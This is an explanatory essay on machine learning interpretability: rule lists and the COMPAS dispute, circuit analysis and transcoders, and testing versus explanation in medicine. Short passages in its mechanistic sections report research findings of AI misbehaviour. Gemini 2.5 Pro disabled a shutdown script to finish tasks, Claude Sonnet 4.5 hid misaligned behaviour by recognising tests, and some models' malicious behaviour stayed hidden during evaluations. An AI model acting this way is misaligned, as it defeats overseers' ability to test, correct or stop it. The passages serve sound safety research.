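Rudin points out that even when a counterfactual is accurate, the smallest change by the bank's measure may not be the easiest one for the applicant. One person might find it easier to pay off $5,000 of debt, and another to find a job that pays $500 more a week. The bank would have to ask each applicant which is easier, and she might discover only by trying that a raise is harder to get than she thought.

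### What readable models look like

Rudin thinks what counts as an interpretable model depends on the field, so she doesn't offer a general definition. For tables of meaningful features, such as age or income, she mostly means models with few parts, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

One kind is a rule list, which a person reads from the top until a rule applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present a program called CORELS that finds such lists. (Rudin is one of the colleagues.) From records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, it produced this model of who will be arrested again within two years:

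1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A man of 22 with two earlier offences is too old for the first rule, but the second applies, so the model predicts an arrest. If he were 24, neither the second nor the third rule would apply, and the model would predict no arrest. His lawyer can work this out without a computer, and can do the same for any other defendant. For a woman of 19 with three earlier offences, the model predicts no arrest, but on her 21st birthday the prediction changes to an arrest, even if she has committed no further offences. A lawyer can notice this oddity and object to it in court without needing a separate explanation of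 the model.

CORELS looks for the list f that minimizes

(share of training records that f gets wrong) + λ · (number of rules in f).

The number λ is the penalty a list receives for each rule it contains. In their main test, Angelino and colleagues set λ to 0.005 and trained on 6,217 people at a time, so an extra rule had to correct the predictions for at least 32 of them to be worth including. The search is hard because 122 candidate conditions can be arranged into about 1.8 million ordered lists of three and about 25 billion ordered lists of five. CORELS avoids checking them all. If the first two rules of a list misclassify so many people that no continuation could beat the best list found so far, the program discards every list that begins with those two rules. When it finishes, it has proved that no other list built from the same conditions scores better on the training data.

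A scoring system is a sum of a few small whole numbers. Doctors have written such systems by hand for decades, and Rudin describes a program, RiskSLIM, that finds them from data. One of its models estimates whether a prisoner will be arrested within three years of release. It has five items, all about age and earlier arrests. A prisoner aged 18 to 24 gets one point, for example, and a prisoner aged 40 or over loses one. The total corresponds to a risk:

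| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

With no earlier arrests, a man of 45 scores −1 and a man of 20 scores 1. The risk of an arrest is 1/(1 + e^(1 − s)), where s is the score, so each point multiplies the odds of an arrest by about 2.7.

An additive model is more flexible. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

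score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

The lender's x² program is an additive model with a single curve. A bank whose additive model used ten features could print ten graphs, and an applicant could read one number off each and add them up. But features in a purely additive model can't interact. If a short time in the job mattered only for people with large debts, the model would miss it.

### The COMPAS dispute

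COMPAS is a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) describe how it works in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. Its maker, Northpointe (now called equivant), collects 137 items of information on each defendant, partly by questionnaire, and the program produces scores from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. Northpointe has published the general form of the calculation but not the weights.

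In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the COMPAS risk scores of more than 10,000 Broward County defendants with their records over the two years after they were scored. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. It also reported that, among those who did reoffend, white defendants had been rated low-risk more often than black defendants.

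ProPublica also tried to find out how the secret program used race. Its reporters fitted their own formula to the scores, using age, criminal history, race and other features, and found that being black raised the score even after accounting for the other features. Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis and got a similar result, but they think ProPublica drew the wrong conclusion. The formula assumed that each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. If that is false, the race term can absorb some of the error.

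For example, suppose a secret program uses only age, and gives 10 points at 20, 4 points at 40 and 2 points at 60. One group has two people aged 20 and one aged 40, and another has two aged 40 and one aged 60. Someone who doesn't know the program fits a formula with a straight line for age and a term for group. The best fit subtracts 0.2 points for every year of age and adds 0.67 points for belonging to the younger group. Someone reading this formula could wrongly conclude that the program used group membership. In the Broward data, the black defendants were younger on average than the white ones.

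To recover the real effect of age, Rudin and colleagues looked at people with no known criminal history before their current arrest, assuming that some of them would have the lowest possible score for their age. These lowest scores fell by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 up to 50 and by 0.021 after that (on the raw scale, before conversion to scores from 1 to 10), whereas Northpointe's documentation implies that they should fall along a straight line. The researchers subtracted this curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder. Adding race to the other features barely helped, reducing the typical error of one method from 0.533 to 0.524. They conjecture that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history.

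The researchers acknowledge that this reconstruction is also uncertain. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of what was left, so much of the score may come from answers about work, education and drug use that they didn't have. Those answers could correlate with race. Two teams studied the same scores carefully and disagreed about what the program does, and neither could check its conclusion because Northpointe had not published the weights.

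ProPublica's error rates don't depend on any reconstruction, because the reporters only had to count scores and outcomes. A readable model wouldn't necessarily have done better on this measure. Angelino and colleagues found the same pattern in their own rule lists, which wrongly predicted arrests for black defendants much more often than for white ones, although none of the lists used race. They suggest this is because the black defendants in the data were younger and had longer records (4.4 earlier crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants). A court that used a rule list would still have the disparity, but everyone could see which rules produced it and argue about whether they were fair.

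The rule lists were about as accurate as COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues divided the 6,907 records with no missing data into ten parts and tested each list on the part left out of its training. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. That difference is three or four people in each test group of about 690.

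COMPAS may not be complex, so this result doesn't show that a simple model can match a complex one. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, people could read the model if it weren't secret. Angelino and colleagues provide a better comparison. They tested the simple model against other methods on the same records, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy between any of the methods.

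There is also little accuracy to lose on these data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset, which raised the share of people who reoffended within two years from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely affects the overall accuracy of the scores. But if only 36.2% reoffend, predicting that nobody will reoffend is right 63.8% of the time, nearly as good as COMPAS or the rule lists. When no method predicts much better than a constant guess, simple and complex methods will have similar accuracy.

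Rudin's case against COMPAS rests on typing errors as well as accuracy. She points out that if people mistype 1% of entries, and the program uses more than 130 of them, most defendants' forms will contain at least one error. With 130 entries, the chance is 73%. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objects that most of the 137 items describe a defendant's needs and do not enter the risk score. This weakens Rudin's point but doesn't remove it, because each of the two risk scores still uses 26 items and two ages, according to the list of inputs in Rudin and colleagues. That would put the chance of an error at about 25%, compared with 3% for a model that uses three entries.

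A secret formula also makes errors harder to correct. After a parole board refused to release him, Glenn Rodríguez found a mistake on his COMPAS form. He couldn't get the decision changed, because without the formula he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score. Simple public scores don't prevent such mistakes, and Angelino and colleagues mention a lawsuit over errors in one with only nine factors. But anyone who finds a mistake in a public score can recalculate the score.

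### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin suspects that what happened with the Broward data is common, and her reason involves the Rashomon set. (The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.) For a given dataset, this is the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

{ f : error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε },

where ε is a small margin that somebody chooses, such as one percentage point. A dataset is finite and noisy, so it can't single out one model as correct, and many models that make different predictions may fall within the margin. Rudin argues that if the set is large and its members are varied enough, it probably contains some that a simpler function could approximate well. The simpler function may then be in the set too. She offers as evidence that very different methods, such as neural networks and random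 forests, often perform about equally well on the same data.

Rudin presents the argument as one about probability. A set can be large without containing anything simple. Millions of neural networks, for example, might classify photographs equally well and all be unreadable. Similarly, there are infinitely many numbers between 0.31 and 0.39, but none has only one decimal place, whereas an interval at least 0.1 wide must contain such a number. The Rashomon set likewise has to be wide compared with the gaps between simple models, however many members it has.

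The argument also depends on someone finding the simple model, which can be harder than training a black box, and on people accepting the margin. A margin of one percentage point may be reasonable if every method's accuracy varies by more than that between test groups, as it did in Broward County. The same margin may be harder to accept in a cancer screening programme with ten million patients, where it amounts to 100,000 people.

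A large Rashomon set also has a drawback, because similarly accurate models can make different predictions about the same person. On seven of the ten divisions of the Broward data, CORELS found lists with three rules, the second of which covered people aged 21 and 22 with two or three earlier offences. On the other three, it found lists with an additional rule for people aged 23 to 25 with the same number of offences. The lists were about equally accurate. For a man of 25 with two earlier offences, the shorter list would predict no arrest and the longer one would predict an arrest. Either list would fully explain its own prediction, but not why the court had used that list. Rudin considers this instability an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes the most sense to them, though a defendant whose prediction depends on that choice might disagree.

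### When simplicity costs accuracy

In a call for research proposals on explainable AI, the US defence research agency DARPA included a graph that depicted easier-to-explain methods as less accurate. Rudin objects that the graph was not based on data and its axes had no units. She calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and ease of explanation, which does not rule out a trade-off in some cases.

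Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, examine when requiring a readable model reduces accuracy. They leave interpretability undefined and assume only that somebody can sort the available models into readable and unreadable ones before looking at the training data. The error of a trained model has two parts. Approximation error is the lowest error that any permitted model could reach. Estimation error is the extra error that arises because limited data may lead engineers to pick the wrong model. Restricting the choice to readable models can never lower the approximation error, and may raise it if the best model is ruled out. But the restriction often lowers the estimation error, because with fewer models to choose from, engineers are less likely to pick one that fits chance patterns in the data.

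As an invented example, suppose that estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, the rate in the general bound that Dziugaite and colleagues use.

| Records | Permitted models | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All | 10% | 6% | 16% |
| 1,000 | Readable only | 13% | 1% | 14% |
| 100,000 | All | 10% | 0.6% | 10.6% |
| 100,000 | Readable only | 13% | 0.1% | 13.1% |

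The readable model is more accurate with 1,000 records and less accurate with 100,000, although only the amount of data has changed. If some readable model were as good as the best model of any kind, so that both approximation errors were 10%, choosing a readable model would not reduce accuracy at either size. Studies that find a trade-off between readability and accuracy and studies that find none may therefore both be correct for their own data.

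Even when an accurate, readable model exists, it may be impractical to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can always learn such a rule in that form. An efficient method exists if engineers accept a longer rule that gives the same answers. But with 20 yes-or-no features, the program would have to choose from up to 64,000 short clauses, and the result might be too long to read. Such worst cases needn't arise in practice, as CORELS solved the Broward problem in under a minute.

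Most of the favourable results concern tabular data with meaningful features, and many come from Rudin and her collaborators. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to predict loan defaults with a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won one of the prizes, and she reports that readable models did as well as black boxes on the data. On an earlier project, she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. The methods differed in accuracy by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The team gained more by reading its models, noticing mistakes in the data, correcting them and retraining.

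This second result suggests that comparisons on a fixed dataset may undervalue readable models. Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* retells the case of a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The model assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, presumably because doctors had treated them more aggressively. The pattern was real, so the model could score well on held-out records from the same hospitals. But if a hospital had used it to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma might have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk. If the model had been a scoring system, a doctor could have seen at once that asthma subtracted points.

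Other evidence suggests that readable models can perform worse. Dziugaite and colleagues cite healthcare research which found that people rejected unreadable models that outperformed readable ones, and concluded that a trade-off was necessary. Angelino and colleagues found that, on records of 29,595 New York police stops, three other methods identified more of the people carrying weapons than CORELS did, but also raised more false alarms. Which method is better there depends on how many unnecessary searches are acceptable for each weapon found. In lending and criminal justice, readable models will probably often be as accurate as unreadable ones, or nearly so, but a bank can find out only by building one.

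### Images, language and models that are too long

The features of a photograph are the brightness and colour of its pixels, and a rule about a single pixel would be meaningless to a person. Rudin accepts that neural networks have a large advantage with image data, and she proposes a network whose last stage people can read. During training, this network selects parts of the training photographs as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the picture resemble each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. A user can see that the network classified a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resembled the prototypes for that species. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they replace.

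Unlike a saliency map, this account describes a calculation that determines the output. The final sum is simple enough to understand, but it adds up similarities computed in earlier layers that nobody can follow. The network might match two heads because of their colour, their outline or the blurred leaves behind them, and the user would see the same pair of pictures in each case.

Rudin gives no comparable example for language. A readable model could sort messages by counting a few words, but a program that answers arbitrary questions in prose has no short list of meaningful inputs from which to build rules. Her argument is a reason not to use such a program to decide who gets parole, but it doesn't help people who already have to rely on one for a task that no rule list can do.

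Simple types of model can also grow too large to understand. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton rejects the common assumption that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are interpretable by nature. If a model is transparent only when a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, a linear model with thousands of features or a very long rule list may be less transparent than a small neural network. A decision tree twenty levels deep can have more than a million endpoints. If a bank used such a tree to screen applicants, a person could trace one applicant's result through twenty questions, but nobody could read the whole tree and say in general whom the bank refuses.

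This objection limits how far Rudin's solution can scale. It doesn't apply to a list of three rules, and she never claims that a list of 10,000 would be readable. But if a task needs thousands of rules, the bank again has a printout that is complete but too long to use, and will want to summarize it.

Short models can mislead too. Lipton notes that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination could be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Someone could read a positive weight correctly and still wrongly conclude that vaccines cause flu. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, adds that reading a model doesn't show which training records shaped it or whether it suits the data. He cites Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have almost the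 same best-fitting line but look very different when plotted. For reasons like these, he recommends using explanation methods on readable models as well.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. She also offers a weaker rule, which would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. The weaker rule fits the evidence better, because the accuracy lost by using a readable model, if any, varies between datasets and nobody knows it in advance. It would also make companies look for readable models. They have little reason to do so otherwise, because a company that charges for each prediction could lose its business to three rules that a judge can memorize.

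## The case for explaining a network through its internal workings

The printout of a network's parameters is complete but unusable, and no rule list can replace a program that answers questions in prose. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to make the printout readable by describing the calculation that the network itself performs, whereas a proxy such as LIME's only imitates the network's outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, lists greater assurance about the behaviour of AI systems among the benefits of progress. Any readable description will leave something out, so researchers need ways to measure how much.

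Most of this work is about language models, which take a text and output a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Nearly all of them are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers for each token and update it layer by layer. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and small networks called MLPs process the information at each token.

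### Three tests of a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found 26 heads that are mainly responsible. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others direct attention away from the repeated name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. A set of parts like this, together with the connections between them, is called a circuit.

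The researchers scored the model by subtracting the logit (the raw score behind the probability) of the wrong name from the logit of the right name. The average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". To score the circuit alone, they switched off every head outside the circuit by replacing the head's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated.

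Write F(M) for the model's score and F(C) for the circuit's. M∖K and C∖K are the model and the circuit with a set of parts K switched off. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests:

| Test | What should hold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(M) and F(C) are close | They differ by 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's score |
| Completeness | F(M∖K) and F(C∖K) are close for every set K of parts of the circuit | Close for most sets tried, but one differs by 3.09 |
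| Minimality | For each part v, there is a set K such that switching off v as well as K changes the circuit's score noticeably | Every part changes it by at least 1% of the model's score |

The first test compares only outputs, so it measures fidelity. "Completeness" here means that the circuit includes every part the model uses for one task, which is much narrower than predicting the model's behaviour across situations. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* points out that measuring a circuit means removing every other component and choosing what to put in its place. The scores depend on this choice, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they used zeros.

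The researchers added the completeness test because they were surprised that switching off all the name movers at once lowered the score by only 5%. Other heads, which don't normally copy the name to the output, had started doing so. The researchers included eight of these backup heads in their circuit. They suspect the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

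A smaller circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit did. It is the better explanation if we judge by outputs alone. But an engineer who relied on it would expect the model to fail once the name movers were off, when its behaviour would hardly change. Knowing about the backup heads matters a great deal for repairing the model or removing an ability from it, though it may not matter for predicting how the intact model completes ordinary sentences.

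Even the circuit with the backup heads was incomplete. Nobody can test every set K, because 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. Random sets and whole categories of heads produced only small gaps between the model and the circuit. But a search that added one part to K at a time, making the gap as large as possible, found the gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The heads in such sets usually came from several categories, and Wang and colleagues could not say what those heads had in common.

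Redundancy also makes the parts hard to find. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right name. If a researcher corrupts one head at a time, the output stays the same, so neither seems to matter. If she starts from a corrupted run and restores one head at a time, the right name comes back each time, so she finds both. When the model needs both heads, corrupting either one breaks the output but restoring only one doesn't repair it, so only the first procedure finds them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) therefore combines the two procedures and uses them to distinguish "OR gates" from "AND gates" within a circuit.

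A circuit can help people predict new behaviour even if it is incomplete. Since GPT-2 small relies on detecting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated Mary's name as well. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, and that the circuit doesn't fully explain why it works.

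The researchers had built their sentences from only 15 templates, and a circuit found this way may not work on other wordings. In one comparison in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit for the same task scored 0.07 for faithfulness on the two-person sentences used to find it and −0.62 on sentences with three people. That circuit kept only 5% of the model's connections, and its score on the two-person sentences was already close to zero, so a better circuit might transfer better.

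### Sparse features and the part left over

Attention heads play many unrelated roles, so knowing what a head does in one kind of sentence doesn't reveal much about what it does in others. Single neurons are no easier to interpret, since many respond to unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons.

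Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, dealt with this by training a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce what a model's MLPs compute. The transcoder is built from "features", only a few of which are active at a time. In outline, it rewrites an MLP's output y as

y = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + e.

Each dᵢ is a fixed pattern of numbers for one feature, aᵢ is how active that feature is (usually zero), and e is the error, the part the features don't reproduce. Training minimizes the squared size of e plus λ times a penalty for active features. A larger λ leaves fewer active features for a person to read but increases the error.

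The researchers name a feature by looking at texts in which it is active. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, for example. These names can be wrong. For sums of two numbers below 100, the researchers could check every possible input, and they found that they had mislabelled many features. They had labelled one feature as responding to any sum that ends in 5, when it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9.

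For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features. On average, 235 were active at each token, and the normalized error was 21.7%. The team also replaced the MLPs in a smaller research model with transcoder features, without the error term. The most probable next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts, which the team had chosen to exclude easy cases.

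Matching the most probable token is an easier test than matching the whole output distribution. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a model, mostly in the early layers, can reconstruct the most probable part of that distribution but not the rest.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the error e back and hold each head's attention pattern (which earlier tokens it draws on) fixed. The rewritten model then gives exactly the same output as the original. But e is defined as whatever makes the numbers agree, so the exact match isn't evidence for the explanation. They compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which has the same weakness as the tangent to the lender's curve.

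### How much of an answer the features account for

The researchers use the rewritten model to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The researchers tested this in the original model by suppressing the "Texas" features and activating "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

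Errors appear in a graph as nodes that influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the influence comes from these error nodes. Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 75% of its input from the words of the prompt and 25% from another error node. The replacement score counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt, so it is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score gives partial credit for each step and is about 0.78.

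One of the real graphs has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph of the same prompt made with a separate transcoder for each layer has almost the same completeness score (0.78), but its replacement score is only 0.37. The second graph explains most individual steps about as well, but it explains far fewer unbroken chains of steps.

Graphs can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes. For a prompt about an acronym, they report what this costs:

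| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This is the kind of curve that Gilpin and colleagues asked for. But the score covers only one output on one prompt, and it doesn't account for what determined the attention patterns. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. A graph could therefore score well and still omit the step that people most want explained.

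Errors are also largest on unusual inputs, which may be the ones a safety auditor cares about. In one case, someone used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The transcoder may also produce the right numbers in a different way from the model. To check, Ameisen and colleagues changed features and compared the predicted effects with the actual effects in the original model. One layer later, the two were fairly similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

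Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The first estimate is an informal judgement by the people who built the method, and the model they studied was small even in 2025. It is still a better guide to how widely the method works than the Dallas example, because they chose to publish examples that worked.

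### Training a network to be readable

The transcoder has some error because it approximates a network that nobody designed to be interpretable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes new language models, trained at OpenAI, that avoid the need for this approximation because most of their weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

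The team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, it removed as much of the model as it could while keeping the error at a set level. The remaining circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary "dense" model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections. Removing the rest of the model barely affected performance on the task, while removing only the circuit severely damaged it.

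One of these circuits let the team predict a mistake. The model has to close a list with two brackets if the list is nested inside another, and with one if it isn't. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and the model outputs two brackets if the average is above a threshold. As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in its first 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes it correctly. If the list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model would wrongly use one bracket. The team found that the whole model, and not just the circuit, did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

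That is a better result than a high fidelity score, because people used an explanation to predict what a model would do in a new situation. But each circuit took a researcher about a day, and the team examined only three by hand, which it chose because they looked simple.

Among models of the same total size, those with more zeros had smaller, more readable circuits but were worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights did better on both measures. Increasing total size could avoid the trade-off if this pattern continued, but the team had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. It describes sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and thinks they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. In preliminary work, it has also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with a translation between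 the two at each layer, in the hope of using the sparse model to explain the dense one.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can make sense of a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. In dense models, the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so an explanation of what it does in one kind of text may not hold in another.

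### Full or partial understanding

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says progress towards it had been disappointing. The error left over by sparse features showed no sign of going away. Experiments are also hard to interpret when models compensate for damage, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads. Current systems also write long chains of text and use other programs, so an account of a single output covers little of what they do. Training the most capable systems from scratch to be readable looked too expensive.

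The team calls full reverse engineering "one bet among several" and does not claim that others should stop pursuing it. Its leader, Neel Nanda, may be more pessimistic. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarizes him as thinking that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recommends that researchers judge their work by objective tasks connected to a safety goal.

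The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Researchers compared its internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts and found a direction associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to understand the rest of the model, and sparse features worked no better than this simple method.

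Gao replies in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that full reverse engineering remains viable, and cites the sparse circuits as progress. He argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to decide between hypotheses that are otherwise hard to tell apart. A commenter on the DeepMind post objects that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another commenter answers that most progress comes from modest steps. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

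*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers judge work on a network's internals only by whether it beats methods that ignore them, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding. This seems right about the incentives, but the DeepMind team does count testing a prediction derived from an explanation as a suitable task, and the bracket circuit would pass such a task.

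If the goal is completeness in Gilpin and colleagues' sense, both sides are partly right. Subtracting a direction changed the results of particular tests, but an auditor can't use that to predict how the model will behave in situations nobody has tried. A full account of the mechanism might make that possible. Nobody has such an account of a leading commercial model, though, and the limited scale of Gao and colleagues' work supports DeepMind's doubts about getting one soon.

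Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, is an example of how far a partial account can go. Its authors wanted to know which words a model's internal state disposes it to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ they computed

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the list of numbers at that layer and h_final the list at the last layer. J is a table of how much a small change in each number of the first list changes each number of the second, averaged over a thousand prompts and many positions in the text. Multiplying an internal state by J, and then applying the model's usual last step, gives a ranking of words. During some evaluations the ranking included "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding patterns could bring out malicious behaviour that had been hidden.

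The method finds only concepts that a single token can name, and its rankings are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Most of the model's features also lie outside the part the method covers. According to Anthropic's summary, a model prevented from using that part can still speak fluently and recall simple facts, but loses its more complex abilities. An auditor might reasonably check that part first for signs of scheming, but finding none would not show that the rest of the network was harmless.

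Some problems can be solved without looking inside the network. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which may not faithfully record its computation, and guessed that the model was treating two instructions as conflicting. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took precedence over everything else, the model complied every time.

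## The case for testing a system instead of explaining it

A hospital could judge whether a diagnostic program is safe by counting how often it is right, without examining how it works. Some philosophers and doctors think this kind of testing is a better safeguard than explanation in high-stakes uses. They argue mainly from medicine, where patients already rely on treatments that nobody can fully explain.

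### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London set out this argument in 2019. People expect experts to be able to justify what they recommend. Engineers can justify a bridge design because they know which forces act on the bridge and how its materials respond. Doctors often know much less about causes. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood. They justify using such drugs on the grounds that they help patients, which trials can establish without explaining how the drugs work.

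London adds that convincing theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this was false.

As Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, reconstructs the argument, London wants hospitals to hold programs to the same standard as other medical interventions. Preferably, that means randomized trials, in which chance decides which patients get the new treatment. Regulators would approve a program for particular tasks, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate program because people can read it is accepting avoidable misdiagnoses. (Rudin would reply that the readable program is often just as accurate.)

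London also addresses the pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. He points out that the model was right about what its data could show, which was how likely patients were to die given the care they usually got. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. London would therefore restrict the model to decisions for which it had been tested. This is a fair point, but a trial of the model for allocating urgent care might have revealed the problem only after some patients with asthma had gone without that care, whereas a doctor could have spotted the problem beforehand in a readable model.

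Testing lets people predict a program's behaviour to a limited extent. Suppose a program makes no mistakes on 3,000 patients whom a hospital picked at random. If its true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of this would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, without knowing anything about how the program reaches its answers. If the program makes 150 mistakes instead, the hospital can expect it to be wrong about roughly one future patient in 20, but can't tell which patients those will be.

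Large trials of medical AI are feasible. The 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites MASAI, a breast-screening trial, as part of the evidence that AI can cut radiologists' workload by up to 44% in some kinds of screening without detecting fewer cancers.

### The interpretability gap

London's argument makes explanations less necessary, but they could still be useful. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current methods cannot justify a decision about a single patient. Cinà, Röber and colleagues summarize this argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025). Explanations can help people study a model in general, but a user often can't tell whether an explanation of one case is sensible and has to rely on unsupported intuition.

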